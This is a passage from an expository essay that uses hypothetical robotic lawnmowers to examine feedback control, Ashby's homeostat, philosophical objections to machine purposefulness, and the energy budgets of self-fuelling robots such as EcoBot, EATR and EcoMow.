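*Feedback on the machine's own state.* Mower C leaves a half-cut strip and drives to its dock because its charge is low. The 1943 scheme has no separate category for such feedback because it defines input as an event outside the object. Someone who can't see the battery reading might think C had changed its mind. A tester can fit a half-empty battery and see whether C returns to its dock sooner, then make the charge sensor read "full" and see whether C keeps mowing until the battery runs out.

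*Control that reorganises itself.* Mower C switches between routines that its designer wrote, so if all of them are wrong for the situation, it has nothing else to try. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine that could reorganise its own control in such a case.

### Ashby's homeostat

Ashby's machine, the homeostat, consisted of four linked units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. As Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, explains, each unit sends the other three a current proportional to how far its magnet has swung from the centre. These currents push the other magnets, whose movements change the currents in turn. Battle (2015), in *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*, gives the equation for each unit:

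ẍᵢ = h Σ aᵢₖxₖ − jẋᵢ

Here xₖ is the output of unit k, and aᵢₖ is the positive or negative weight of its effect on unit i. The constant h sets the strength of the push and j sets the drag. With some sets of weights, the magnets settle in the middle and return there if someone moves them. With others, each movement causes a bigger one until the magnets swing out to their limits.

Whether this ordinary feedback works depends on the wiring, and a second feedback loop changes the wiring. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and a rotary switch starts stepping through its 25 positions. Each position gives the unit different weights, which Ashby took from a table of random numbers. The switch keeps stepping until a new set of weights brings the magnet back. Four such switches allow 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. The machine drops each combination that fails and keeps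 the first that works, without calculating which one would help.

Ashby tested the homeostat with disturbances that would make an ordinary controller fail. In one trial the operator reversed a connection, so that a unit's corrections made its error worse. The magnet moved further and further off centre, the switch moved one step, and the new weights happened to restore stability. After another reversal, the switch tried three positions that failed before reaching a fourth that worked. In a different trial the operator joined two magnets with a glass fibre, which nobody had thought of when the machine was built. The machine found weights that kept it stable with the fibre in place, but became unstable again when the operator removed the fibre.

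Ashby compares the homeostat with an autopilot whose connections to the ailerons (the wing flaps that make an aircraft roll) are reversed. The autopilot makes every roll worse and keeps doing so to the end, whereas a homeostat would try other settings until one levelled the plane. If we similarly swapped the wires to mower C's wheel motors, it would steer away from its dock every time it tried to reach it, until the battery ran out.

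A reorganising mower might recover, but only if it had enough time. Ashby points out that the limits that trigger a change must lie inside the limits of survival. If it takes an hour to tell from the battery whether a new setting works, the mower can't try many bad settings before the battery runs out.

Ashby thought animals adapt in the same way. He quotes the biologist Herbert Jennings on *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal. When particles drift into its mouth, it bends aside, then reverses its water current, then contracts into its tube. If the particles return, it contracts at once, and eventually it leaves. The tester can therefore repeat the same disturbance and look for a lasting change in the response. Such a change isn't conclusive, because a designer may have built in both responses. Reversing a connection is a better test, provided the designer didn't plan for it.

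In Di Paolo's lecture notes (2006), stepping switches are only one way to build the second loop. However it is built, an essential variable must be able to change the settings that govern behaviour when it goes outside its limits.

Battle used a two-unit homeostat to control a wheeled robot. Its main essential variable was the light from a single lamp. Every three seconds the robot checked whether it was getting enough light, and if not, it picked new weights at random. Battle counted a solution as stable if it lasted a minute. In one solution the robot circled the lamp in reverse, about once every 6.7 seconds. In many others it spun on the spot, which is an easy way to keep the light constant. A mower that reorganised itself only to keep its battery charged might likewise learn to stay in its dock.

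The homeostat can find new ways to keep its magnets central, but it cannot change that goal. Ashby chose the 45-degree limit, just as Husqvarna chose the battery level at which its mower returns to its charging station.

### Controlling what the sensor reports

Powers went further than Ashby and claimed that living things control what they perceive, not what they do. Richard Marken's foreword to Powers's *Living Control Systems* (1989) contrasts this with the usual view in psychology that behaviour is a movement that something else triggers. Riegler, in *The paradox of autonomy*, quotes Powers's definition of behaviour as "the process by which organisms control their input sensory data". Riegler adds that designers concentrate on a machine's output, such as whether a robotic lawnmower cuts the grass efficiently.

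A little algebra shows what Powers had in mind. Let q be a mower's measured speed, r the speed it is set to keep, and d the change in speed that a slope would cause if the mower did nothing. The controller's output is o = G(r − q), where G, the gain, is how strongly it reacts to an error. Since q = o + d,

q = (Gr + d) / (1 + G)

Suppose a hill would slow an uncontrolled mower by 10 centimetres a second. If G is 9, the controlled mower slows by 10 / (1 + 9) = 1 centimetre a second, while its output rises by 9. The motors' effort changes a lot to keep the speed reading nearly the same. Someone who recorded only the effort would see that the machine reacts to hills but could miss that it is holding its speed.

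The machine keeps its sensor reading steady, but that reading may be wrong. If the mower measures its speed by counting wheel turns and the wheels slip on wet grass, the reading can match the target speed exactly while the mower stands still.

It is less certain that all animal behaviour works like this. Cziko (1992), in *Objections to PCT Answered*, a message to a mailing list on Powers's theory, reports that psychologists often objected that feedback is too slow for many actions and that animals can still act after losing sensation. The striking snake seems to support the first objection. A defender of the theory could answer that a snake which misses can strike again, so feedback works between strikes, if not during them. That is plausible for the snake, but it doesn't show that every fast movement is part of some slower loop. Someone testing a mower can use Powers's method without settling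 this question.

### Random turns and maps

A mower that turns at random whenever it meets an obstacle has no record of which parts of the lawn it has cut. If its passes fall evenly but at random, and it has driven far enough to cut an area k times the size of the lawn, the share still uncut is about e⁻ᵏ. After one lawn's worth of driving, 37% is uncut, and it takes three lawns' worth to reduce that to 5%. A mower that drives in neat strips with a tenth of overlap needs about 1.1 lawns' worth.

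A mower has to track its position to drive in strips. Models on sale in 2025 and 2026 use several methods, often in combination. Some use satellite positioning. A fixed station nearby measures the error in the satellite signals and sends corrections, so the mower can determine its position to within a few centimetres. Lidar measures the distance to walls and trees by timing the reflections of laser pulses. A camera can track landmarks from one image to the next and help recognize a hedgehog or a garden hose. The mower combines these readings with a stored map and a record of finished strips.

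The disturbance test distinguishes mower B from a mapping mower. If we move B ten metres and restart it, it continues from there. A mapping mower can work out its new position and drive back to the unfinished strip. If we put a chair in its way, it can go round the chair and rejoin its line. The mapping mower controls how much of its map remains unmown, which B cannot do. But if its blade falls off and nothing on board detects this, it will drive over the whole lawn and mark the job as finished.

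Better navigation is a step towards agency under some theories. A map is a model of part of the world, and a mower that uses one to compare routes meets part of Adlam and colleagues' definition. If the mower also predicts where a child is about to run, it belongs in the same class as the cat in the 1943 scheme. Better navigation also brings the machine closer to agency if agency is mainly a matter of making decisions.

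In other respects, the mower with lidar and a map is only a better tool. In Franklin's terms, lidar improves its sensing and the map improves its choice of actions, but neither changes its drive to cover the lawn. He also advises designers to model the environment only when they must, because frequent sampling uses fewer resources and often works better, so B's lack of a map could be good engineering on a small lawn. A map doesn't improve the battery or the blades, and a mower that relies on satellites may stop under a large tree where one that moves at random would keep going.

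### How the test misleads

A mower that wanders and turns unpredictably can look more like an animal than one that drives in straight lines, even though the straight-driving mower makes more use of its sensors. Appearances can also mislead in the other direction.

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of imaginary toy vehicles in his 1984 book *Vehicles*. One has two light sensors at the front, each wired to the wheel motor on its own side so that more light makes the motor run faster. When a lamp stands to the left, the left wheel speeds up and the vehicle turns right, away from the lamp, slowing down as it reaches the dark. If we cross the two wires, the vehicle turns towards the lamp and hits it at speed. Braitenberg called the first vehicle a coward and the second aggressive, although he knew that each had only two wires running from its sensors to its motors. He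 argued that inventing such a machine is much easier than working out its mechanism by watching it.

The idea goes back to at least 1915, when the psychologist Edwin Holt imagined a creature with a light-sensitive spot on each side that drives the fin on the opposite side (Nahas, 2025, *Organisms as Agents*). With one spot and one fin it can only turn in a circle, but with two of each it swims towards the light. The neurophysiologist Grey Walter later built light-seeking robots, his "tortoises", which are described below.

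These machines pass the disturbance test, as they should. If we move the lamp, Holt's creature changes course, and if we cover one spot, it goes back to circling. The test shows what a machine responds to and what it compensates for, and a machine may need only two wires to do both. Passing therefore doesn't show that Holt's creature likes the light.

A capable system can also look inert. A thermostat in a room at the right temperature does nothing, and neither does a homeostat with its magnets in the middle. Mower C with a full battery may sit in its dock all afternoon because its schedule doesn't start until evening. A tester who sees no response has learned only that the machine did not counter that disturbance, at that strength and at that time. It is worth trying a bigger or different disturbance before classifying the machine as inert.

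### Taylor's objection

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought that the 1943 account counted far too many things as purposeful. Taylor (1950) points out in a footnote to *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* that if behaviour is any change of an object relative to its surroundings, a perfectly still object "exhibits 'behavior'" when other things move around it. Rosenblueth and colleagues had used the roulette wheel and the clock as examples of machines without a purpose. As Nahas recounts, Taylor replied that adding a weight to the roulette wheel, or waiting for the clock to break down at midnight on New Year's Eve, would give each machine a definite final condition and therefore, on the 1943 account, a purpose.

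In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that there was "little, if anything, in our paper to which [Taylor] does not emphatically object". According to Nahas, they revised their classification to allow for passive purposeful behaviour, and gave the compass and the weighted roulette wheel as examples. So they accepted part of what Taylor had meant as an absurd result.

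They also insisted that purpose must be "recognizable from the nature of the act" and not from the structure of the thing that acts. In a passage quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, they imagined a car following a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it makes to our analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human or a set of mechanical sensors and controls is steering.

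This is a good reply about the car. Whoever or whatever is steering, the car swerves when the man swerves, and the man has the same reason to jump over a wall. The reply is less convincing about the clock. We doubt that a stopped clock was aiming at midnight because it would not have corrected itself if someone had moved its hands, and the disturbance test excludes it for the same reason. The weighted wheel does return to its resting place after a push, but it has no sensor to block, so it fails the last step. That step requires looking inside the object, which Rosenblueth and Wiener wanted to avoid.

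The 1943 definition has another difficulty, which Nahas traces to the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry. A person may hunt for a pin when there is no pin in the room. If a goal is a relation to some object in the surroundings, it is hard to say what this search is directed at. Mower C raises the same problem when someone has taken its dock away, because it searches as before with no signal from the dock to guide it. The easiest explanation is that C's program and charge reading set what would count as success, in which case we have to look inside the machine to find its goal.

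With these repairs, a thermostat still passes the test, and the test cannot show whether the goal belongs to the machine or to its designer. Taylor was right that machines easily count as purposeful under the 1943 account. But that account was meant to classify machines and living things together, not to pick out animals.

### Verdicts on the six mowers

| Mower | Disturbance | Likely result | Highest grade of control |
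|---|---|---|---|
| A | Turn it through 90 degrees | Drives its remaining runs in the wrong direction | Fixed sequence |
| B | Move the boundary wire | Turns back at the new edge | Feedback on the outside world |
| C | Fit a half-empty battery | Heads for its dock sooner | Feedback on its own state |
| D | Shade its panels when its charge is low | Moves to a sunnier place | Feedback on its own state |
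| E | Take clippings out of its fuel store | Collects more, if it has a fuel gauge | Feedback on its own state, if it has a gauge |
| F | Fit a blunt blade | Replaces the blade | Feedback on its own state |

Mower F does not reach the highest grade, because a rule for replacing a blunt blade can be as fixed as a rule for returning to a dock. If someone swapped F's motor wires and its designer had not listed this fault, F would keep steering the wrong way. A version of mower C with a homeostat inside might recover, and would then rank above F on this test even though it still drew its power from the mains. The thermostat ranks with B. The sheep ranks above all six mowers, because a ewe with an injured leg finds a new way of walking without being given a rule for it.

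## Working out the energy budget

The tests so far show how a machine controls itself, but not whether it can obtain its own energy. To find out, we decide where the machine ends, list everything that crosses that boundary, and compare what comes in with what the machine uses. Where we draw the boundary can reverse our conclusion about mower C.

### Where the machine ends

Mower C's charge comes from a power station through the grid, the house wiring, the dock and a pair of metal contacts. We could draw the machine's boundary at several points along this chain.

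Suppose we count only the part that drives around as the machine. When its battery is low, C drives to a particular place on the lawn and recharges, much as a sheep walks to better grass. C gets all the energy it uses through its own behaviour, so it meets the definition of self-sufficiency.

If we count the dock as part of the machine, electricity enters through a cable that an electrician connected, and the owner pays the bill. Nothing C does brings the electricity in, so C is no longer self-sufficient, although C itself has not changed. If we also include the house, and its roof has enough solar panels, the whole system runs on sunlight, as mower D does. If we include the owner too, even mower B counts as self-sufficient because the owner plugs it in, which makes the test useless.

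In *Artificial Metabolism*, Ieropoulos, Melhuish and Greenman consider a robot much like C, which returns to a base when its battery is low. They accept that its control decisions may be autonomous, but object that it could not replenish its energy "without a human in the loop". This is plainly true of B. C can recharge at its dock without a person's help, and needs people only to keep the dock supplied.

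It matters who fills a dock, because some docks would not need people to do it. *Energetically autonomous robots* (Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues, 2006) describes a plan by roboticists in Bristol for SlugBot, a robot that would catch slugs on farmland. Several robots would drop their slugs into a shared digester, which would produce methane for a fuel cell, and the robots would recharge from that. The paper compares this with leafcutter ants, which carry leaves home and live on the fungus that grows on them. Each robot would depend on an external power source, but the robots and digester together would form a system that collects its own fuel.

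Microbes raise a similar problem. The Bristol group's later robots, the EcoBots, get their electricity from live bacteria. In *Artificial symbiosis*, Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues describe this as a partnership in which the robot houses and feeds the bacteria and takes some of their energy in return. A sheep also relies on microbes in its stomach to break down grass it could not digest alone. If we count those microbes as part of the sheep, we should count an EcoBot's bacteria as part of the robot. However, a lamb picks up its microbes from its mother and the field, whereas researchers injected the EcoBots' bacteria.

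For the mowers, it is simplest to draw the boundary around whatever travels with the machine and to use the same rule for all six. We then have to list everything that crosses the boundary, because a budget that counts only fuel can miss other supplies the machine uses up. Melhuish and colleagues note that the first food-powered robots slowly used up two kinds of chemical besides their sugar, and could not easily have replaced either from their surroundings.

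### The balance

Over one work-refuel cycle, the machine must gain at least as much energy as it spends:

E(gained) ≥ E(work) + E(travel) + E(sensing) + E(standby)

This is not enough by itself, because a mower may gain more than it spends over a week and still stop with a flat battery on Tuesday. So the energy in its store must also stay above zero at every moment t:

Q(t) = Q₀ + (energy gained up to t) − (energy spent up to t) > 0

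Here Q₀ is the energy in the store at the start. The store also has an upper limit, so a machine with a full battery wastes any further energy it could have collected.

Melhuish and colleagues define an agent as energetically autonomous if it can keep itself in a viable state for long periods without falling into "irrecoverable debt in any vital resource". The robot must get its energy from its environment, and its tasks must need more energy in total than it had at the start, which excludes a machine that simply carries a battery large enough for all its tasks. The definition is stricter than an energy balance because it also covers other vital resources, such as water. They compare their robot to the biologist Stuart Kauffman's idea of an autonomous agent, which a later section discusses, except that their robot does not have to reproduce itself. They consider NASA's solar-powered Mars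 rover Spirit to meet their definition already.

A planned experiment shows how to check this. The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot* reports that Ieropoulos wanted to put a new robot, EcoBot-IV, in a closed arena with maggots, which would hatch into flies for it to catch. The researchers would calculate how long the robot could run on the energy they gave it at the start. If it ran longer, the flies must have supplied the rest. The same check works for a mower, provided nobody refuels or recharges it during the test.

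### Mowers C and D

The figures for C and D below are assumptions that are plausible for a small mower but don't describe any particular model. The lawn measures 500 square metres. The mower has a blade 20 centimetres wide, drives at 0.4 metres a second and works six hours a day. It passes over about 1,700 square metres a day, nearly three and a half times the lawn's area. If it turns at random, a day's mowing leaves about 3% of the lawn uncut. It draws 25 watts while mowing: 10 for the blade, 12 for the wheels and 3 for sensing and computing. In standby it draws 2 watts. Its battery holds 50 watt-hours (Wh).

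Mower C works four rounds a day. In each round it mows for an hour and a half, which uses 37.5 Wh, then spends six minutes driving to its dock with the blade off, which uses another 1.5 Wh. It arrives with 11 Wh left, enough to search for about 44 more minutes if the dock is hard to find. Including standby, C uses about 191 Wh a day.

A 40-watt charger takes about an hour to replace the energy C uses on each round. If C spent the rest of its time in the dock with the mains on, it could take in up to 700 Wh a day, 3.7 times what it needs. During a power cut, a full battery would keep C in standby for 25 hours.

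Mower D makes no trips to a dock, so it uses 186 Wh a day. Suppose it has 0.4 square metres of panel with an efficiency of 20%, and loses 15% of the output in charging and patches of shade. On a clear summer day with 5 kilowatt-hours of sunlight per square metre, it gains

0.4 × 5,000 × 0.20 × 0.85 = 340 Wh

This is 1.8 times what D needs. The energy averages about 28 watts over twelve hours of daylight, slightly more than D uses while mowing. D has to mow while the sun shines, because its battery can hold only a small part of the day's energy. It also has to stop in the evening with its battery about half full, or it will not last the night in standby.

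On a dull day with a fifth as much sunlight, D gains only 68 Wh. If it kept to its schedule, it would be short by 118 Wh and would run down a full battery before the day was over. Over five such days, the shortfall would equal almost twelve full battery charges. Standby takes 48 Wh a day, so D can get through any number of these days if it mows for no more than about 50 minutes on each, though the grass will grow longer. In midwinter, with less than about 0.7 kilowatt-hours of sunlight per square metre a day, even standby uses more energy than the panels collect.

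A mower that navigates well enough to drive in neat strips needs to cover only about 1.1 times the lawn's area, so mowing takes 48 Wh a day instead of 150 Wh. If the extra sensors drew no additional power, this would halve D's total energy use. A map can therefore make a small panel sufficient by reducing the energy the mower needs.

Robotic Technology Inc.'s *EATR*, on the project described below, states that solar energy alone is insufficient for most ground vehicles. A lawnmower is an exception because it is light and slow and has no deadline. The Mars rovers show how much speed a machine can lose by relying on sunlight. According to The Engineer, the rover Opportunity took more than six years to drive 30 kilometres, while the crew of Apollo 17 covered more than 34 kilometres on the Moon in three days.

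### Burning the clippings

Mower E could burn its clippings or digest them. Suppose the lawn grows 2 grams of grass (dry weight) per square metre a day, so that E collects a kilogram a day. *EATR* (Finkelstein, 2010), a set of slides by the head of the company behind that project, puts the energy in dry vegetation at about 2 kilowatt-hours a pound, or 4.4 a kilogram. Finkelstein assumes that an engine and generator turn 25% of the heat into electricity. On these figures, burning the clippings would give E 1,100 Wh of electricity a day.

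E also uses more energy. If the furnace and engine double the energy that the wheels need, this adds 72 Wh a day. If pressing a kilogram of grass into pellets takes 100 Wh, E needs about 360 Wh in all. It still gains three times as much as it uses.

Drying the grass could use up most of that margin. If fresh grass is 80% water, each kilogram of dry matter comes with four kilograms of water, and boiling this off takes about 2.9 kilowatt-hours, two thirds of the energy in the grass. E might do all the drying with waste heat from its engine, as Finkelstein suggests for wet vegetation, but it would have to capture nearly nine tenths of that heat. If E had to burn extra grass for the drying, it would get about 380 Wh of electricity per kilogram of dry matter and would barely break even. A small engine may also be much less efficient than the one Finkelstein had in mind. At 10% efficiency, E would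 get 440 Wh if waste heat did all the drying, but only about 150 Wh if it had to burn grass for it. A mower could avoid most of this energy use by leaving the cut grass to dry in the sun, as farmers do to make hay.

Jason Force, a graduate student at George Mason University, tried to build such a mower, the EcoMow. Digital Trends' *This robotic lawnmower uses the grass it cuts as fuel* describes the design. A low-power bar cutter trims the grass, and a press forms it into dry pellets under heat and pressure. A gasifier, a small reactor, turns the pellets into a burnable gas, which the machine filters, cools and mixes with air to run an engine. An onboard alternator powers the electrical systems. The owner has to load some pellets at the start, but this doesn't count against the machine if it then makes its own.

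George Mason University's *Student's Robotic Mower Reaches Far Beyond the Lawn* (2014) describes a guidance vehicle made from an electric hobby truck, together with a gasifier, an engine, an air filter and a gas mixer. The prototype did not yet have a complete fuel system, and Force was still looking for money to build one.

People who worked with gasifiers doubted the idea. In *EcoMow*, a message to a gasification mailing list, Miles (2014) called it tantalizing but wrote that the student had "clearly never run a pellet mill" or tried to compress grass in the field. Thomas Reed added on the same list that grass is usually wet when people mow it, so drying would be the first and most important step. The figures above support Reed's point. Digital Trends reported that Force had already solved many of the toughest technical problems, but a prototype without a complete fuel system could not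 show that the machine would get at least as much energy from grass as it used.

Sustainable Brands' *Grass-Powered Mower Could Be Game-Changer for Suburban Lawns, Developing Nations Alike* reports that investors feared customers would not like the mower after $2 million of development, including work to make it safe around pets and children. Force turned to a bigger machine for hay fields, the Iron Goat. Farm Show's *Self-Fueling Forage Harvester* explains that it dries the crop with engine heat, makes pellets, burns some of them and unloads the rest for feed or fuel. Force said the machine was ready for the field. By 2017, IEEE, the engineers' association, was presenting his company as a producer of cheaper animal feed.

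The EATR (Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot) was a much larger project. DARPA, the American military's research agency, funded it to develop a vehicle that could forage for plants and run without refuelling. A robot arm would cut vegetation and lift it into a shredder, and a furnace would burn the shredded plants to heat an external combustion engine that charged a battery. Finkelstein estimated that a converted military truck could drive 100 miles on 150 pounds of dry vegetation.

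We can also estimate from his slides how much energy foraging would use. He put the draw of the brush mower at 10 kilowatts and the shredder at 1, with another 400 watts for the arm, sensors and processors. Running all of these for the 15 minutes he allowed for taking in 150 pounds of vegetation would use 2.85 kilowatt-hours. If dry, the vegetation would yield 75 kilowatt-hours, so harvesting would use less than 4% of the energy it brought in, not counting the drive to find the plants. For freshly cut vegetation, which he rated at 0.6 kilowatt-hours a pound, the share rises to about 13%.

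These are planning estimates, and the project built much less than the slides describe. Biodiesel Magazine's *Biomass robot project progresses* reports that a partner company connected a compact furnace to its steam generator and made enough steam for a 16-horsepower engine, as part of an $850,000 project. In the planned demonstration, the engine would only power equipment such as the sensors and the arm, not drive the vehicle. In June 2010 Finkelstein was still seeking partners to invest in a full prototype.

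### Digesting the clippings

The other way to use food is a microbial fuel cell. Bacteria in a chamber without oxygen break down the food and release electrons, which an electrode collects. The electrons flow through the robot's circuit to a second electrode. Hydrogen ions reach the same electrode through a membrane between the two halves of the cell. In the best designs for robots, the ions and electrons combine there with oxygen from the air to form water.

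Stuart Wilkinson of the University of South Florida built the sugar-fed robot Gastronome. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Living Off the Land*, he got the idea after one of his students forgot to vent some bottles of home-brewed beer in 1996 and they exploded. Wilkinson first thought of feeding sugar to yeast and using the gas to drive a robot's wheels, but the gas would not have powered a computer or a radio. He then found the British electrochemist Peter Bennetto's work on drawing electricity from microbes. In August 2000, Commercial Motor's *Monster Munchies* announced Gastronome's first public showing, under the name Chew Chew.

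Gastronome was a metre long and ran on 12 wheels. Bristol Robotics Laboratory puts its charging time at 18 hours for every 15 minutes of power. A mower with that ratio would need to charge for 18 days to mow for six hours. Gastronome also carried a bank of nickel-cadmium batteries, according to the review *Recent Applications, Challenges, and Future Prospects of Microbial Fuel Cells*.

Wilkinson (2001), in *Hungry for success*, compared the energy density of various foods with that of batteries and gasoline, and argued that robots with stomachs could keep working outdoors where existing methods failed. Food does store energy well. On Finkelstein's figures, a kilogram of dry grass could keep a mower in standby for more than three weeks. But extracting the energy quickly enough to do any work is much harder.

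The Bristol group ran into this difficulty with each of its robots. The Engineer reports that SlugBot's arm could find and catch slugs, but that its energy system was never going to produce enough power to run it. EcoBot-I, the first of the series, weighed 960 grams and ran on eight sugar-fed cells with no battery. It stored the cells' output in capacitors until it had enough energy for a short burst of movement towards a light. Ieropoulos and colleagues give its efficiency as about 1.56%.

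EcoBot-II ran on whole dead flies and took its oxygen from the air. In the long runs, Melhuish and colleagues put one fly in each of its eight cells. The flies contained 701 joules, and the robot got 9.5 joules of output from them over 264 hours, an efficiency of 1.35%. Mower C uses 9.5 joules in less than half a second. About every 14 minutes, EcoBot-II moved for two or three seconds, measured the temperature and sent the reading by radio. It took six hours to travel half a metre in the short trials and covered about two metres in an average run of 11 days.

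The robot depended on the researchers, who loaded the flies by hand, wetted the electrodes with artificial seawater (typically every day for the first five days), and added rainwater every week. In the paper on symbiosis, Ieropoulos and colleagues claim only "some partial form of energetic autonomy" for the robot, which seems about right.

EcoBot-III could collect food and water and get rid of its waste. The Engineer describes 48 cells in two tiers, supplied by pumps from an artificial stomach, on a robot that ran along a steel track between wastewater and tap water. Popular Science's *Self-Sustaining Robot Equipped with New Artificial Gut Eats, and Excretes* (2010) reports that it used 1% of the chemical energy in its food. *EcoBot-III* (Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues, 2010) states that it ran for seven days before a mechanical failure required human help. The review *Microbial fuel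 cells* calls it the first self-sustainable robot of this kind. It closed its energy budget for a week but did almost no work beyond collecting food to keep itself running. The arena also had a thermostat, so heat crossed the system's boundary as well.

A digesting mower needs no pellets or drying, so it uses about 258 Wh a day. At EcoBot-II's efficiency, its kilogram of grass would yield 60 Wh, less than a quarter of what it needs. To run on that grass, it would need an efficiency of about 6%. That is conceivable, because in bench tests the cells with air electrodes averaged 16% on flies and almost 10% on peach. But their efficiency on sugar was only 0.2%, so we can't assume they would do well on grass.

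Power is a worse problem than efficiency. The mower needs almost 11 watts on average, day and night. Melhuish and colleagues report an average of about 20 microwatts per cell, so the mower would need more than 500,000 cells. At 78 grams each, they would weigh about 42 tonnes.

Cells have improved since then. *Row-bot* (2015) reports a swimming robot with a single cell that generated more energy than the robot required. The robot opens at both ends to take in fresh liquid. The University of Bristol's *A row-bot that loves dirty water* adds that the water must contain enough energy. *Toward Energetically Autonomous Foraging Soft Robots* (Philamore, Ieropoulos and colleagues, 2016) describes a soft mouth and stomach for such robots, and makes total energy self-sufficiency a requirement for complete autonomy.

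A more recent robot, modelled on a water strider, used cells that produced 135 microwatts per square centimetre, according to the review *Bioinspired underwater soft robots* (2025). If a bigger cell produced as much power for its area, which is far from certain, the digesting mower would need about 8 square metres of it. That is a great improvement on 42 tonnes, but the mower would still have to fold this area into its body and keep all of it fed and wet. Other types of fuel cell produce far more power for their area. *Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon* gives figures of about 1 milliwatt per square centimetre for biological cells, about 60 for methanol cells and 300 to 400 for one common type of hydrogen cell.

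Batteries remain the main power source even for soft underwater robots, which are surrounded by food. The same 2025 review describes a robotic fish that swam for 108 days, driven by the contractions of living heart cells. Heart cells need nourishment, so anyone deciding whether the fish is an exception would have to find out where that nourishment came from.

| Mower and conditions | Gained per day (Wh) | Used per day (Wh) | Gained ÷ used |
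|---|---|---|---|
| C, mains on | up to 700 | 191 | 3.7 |
| D, clear summer day | 340 | 186 | 1.8 |
| D, dull day, normal mowing | 68 | 186 | 0.4 |
| D, dull day, no mowing | 68 | 48 | 1.4 |
| E, 25% engine, waste heat dries the grass | 1,100 | 360 | 3.1 |
| E, 10% engine, waste heat dries the grass | 440 | 360 | 1.2 |
| E, 25% engine, burns extra grass for drying | 380 | 360 | 1.1 |
| E, 10% engine, burns extra grass for drying | 150 | 360 | 0.4 |
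| E, digesting, as efficient as EcoBot-II | 60 | 258 | 0.2 |

C has the most comfortable energy margin, and D's is good enough if it can wait for the weather. A version of E that burns its fuel might work, but its margin depends almost entirely on drying. A version that digests its fuel would fall far short with the cells used in EcoBot-II. Mower F has the same budget as E, except that it also needs energy for its repairs.

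### Sockets and pastures

No animal makes its own energy. The ewe gets hers from grass, which got it from the sun, and a farmer may have sown and fertilized the grass. She depends on her pasture much as mower C depends on its dock, so it seems unfair to count that dependence against C when deciding whether it is an agent.

This argument is right that we can't count C's outside energy source against it, because everything that moves gets its energy from outside. It is also right that it shouldn't matter much that people made the source. A fox that lives on food from dustbins feeds itself, even if people bought and threw away all of that food.

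One possible difference between C and an animal is that C's electricity arrives ready to use, but this does not show that C fails to feed itself. A sheep has to bite, chew and digest its food, whereas a power station has already done the equivalent work for C. Melhuish and colleagues list refined fuel among the problems of the early robots. But animals also differ in how much they process their food. A tapeworm absorbs food that its host has already digested, and it is still an animal. The amount of processing shows how much of the conversion happens inside the boundary.

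A more important difference is what each can do when its supply fails. In a power cut, C can only wait. When the ewe has grazed one corner bare, she moves to another, and then perhaps starts on the hedge. The grass also grows back without anyone supplying it. If all the people left tomorrow, C's dock would soon lose power, but the ewe could still be eating next summer. A koala lives on eucalyptus leaves, a diet almost as narrow as C's, but no one has to keep supplying them.

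Suppose C could find and use any socket in town, including some powered by wind turbines that run for years unattended. Its position would be much like the fox's, although it would still run on electricity from a socket. If the farmer keeps the ewe in a barn for the winter and brings her hay every morning, she depends on him for those months at least as much as C depends on the electricity company. So a socket counts against a machine only to the extent that it is a single supply that other people must keep going.

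The ewe in the barn and the sheepdog fed by its owner are still agents, so failing the energy test doesn't make something an ordinary machine. Passing doesn't prove much about agency either, since D passes in good weather with a panel and a simple rule about shade. The test shows only whether something can get its own energy from a particular supply, so the result should name that supply. C can recharge itself on a lawn with a live dock, and D on a lawn with enough sun.

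The energy budget also depends on the period it covers. Over one summer, we can leave out the energy used to make the mower. Over twenty years, the owner will have bought new batteries, motors and perhaps panels, all made with energy that the mower never collected. Even mower F fits spares made in a factory. The ewe grows wool and heals cuts using energy and materials from the same grass that gives her the energy to walk.

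## Testing how the machine chooses between working and refuelling

Mower C can take in 3.7 times as much energy as it uses in a day, but it can still run out in the middle of the lawn if it mows for half an hour too long before turning back. So besides taking in enough energy overall, the machine has to stop working while it can still reach its fuel, and go back to work afterwards.

Wawerla's *Task-Switching for Self-Sufficient Robots* (2010) divides the work-refuel cycle into four phases: working, travelling to the fuel, refuelling and travelling back. Only working earns anything for the owner. In each cycle, C mows for 90 minutes, takes six minutes to drive to its dock and charges for about an hour.

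In *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots* (1997), David McFarland, who studied animal behaviour at Oxford, and his colleague Emmet Spier treat a similar cycle as a loop through the values of the robot's essential variables. The robot can keep going if the loop returns to its starting point, but if each round starts a little lower than the last, the loop drifts towards a lethal limit. If C left its dock with one watt-hour less each time, it would use up its 11 watt-hours of reserve in eleven rounds and fail to get home on the third day.

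A robot can also fail by spending too long charging. In the textbook chapter *Embodied Cognitive Science*, Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier imagine a robot that collects drink cans but sits at its charging station for so long that it can never catch up with the litter. They call this an irrecoverable deficit and suggest that a self-sufficient agent is one that avoids such deficits. They point out that grass also keeps growing while a robot charges. A mower that never left its dock would fail this test, even though its battery would always be full.

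### Self-sufficiency and autonomy

McFarland distinguished self-sufficiency from autonomy. In a passage that Wawerla quotes, he said an autonomous agent must have some motivation and cognition, organized so that an outsider "cannot obtain sufficient knowledge to control" it. In the Arctic summer, a robot with solar panels is self-sufficient without doing anything clever. The Mars rovers collect their own energy but, according to Wawerla, move only when mission control tells them to.

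Wawerla argues that the dependence runs the other way, because whoever refuels a robot has some control over it. This is true only up to a point, since a sheepdog's owner can withhold its food but can't use that to decide what the dog does all day.

*Embodied Cognitive Science* treats autonomy as a matter of degree and as a relation between two agents. The less A knows about B's internal state, the less A can control B, and the more autonomous B is relative to A. Mower C would then have almost no autonomy relative to the engineer who programmed it, and rather more relative to a neighbour. On this view alone, a loose wire that nobody knew about would make a mower more autonomous. McFarland's requirement of motivation and cognition rules out that result.

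Many engineers don't make the distinction. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) found no commonly accepted definition of autonomy in artificial life or cognitive science, and noted that roboticists often use the word for a machine's self-sufficiency. The tests below concern self-sufficiency, and a mower that passes them may still be entirely predictable.

### Battery thresholds

The simplest rule is to turn back when the charge falls to a fixed level. This works well on C's lawn of 500 square metres, because the dock is never far away. It works less well on a bigger site, such as a solar farm where the furthest row of panels is 1,200 metres from the dock.

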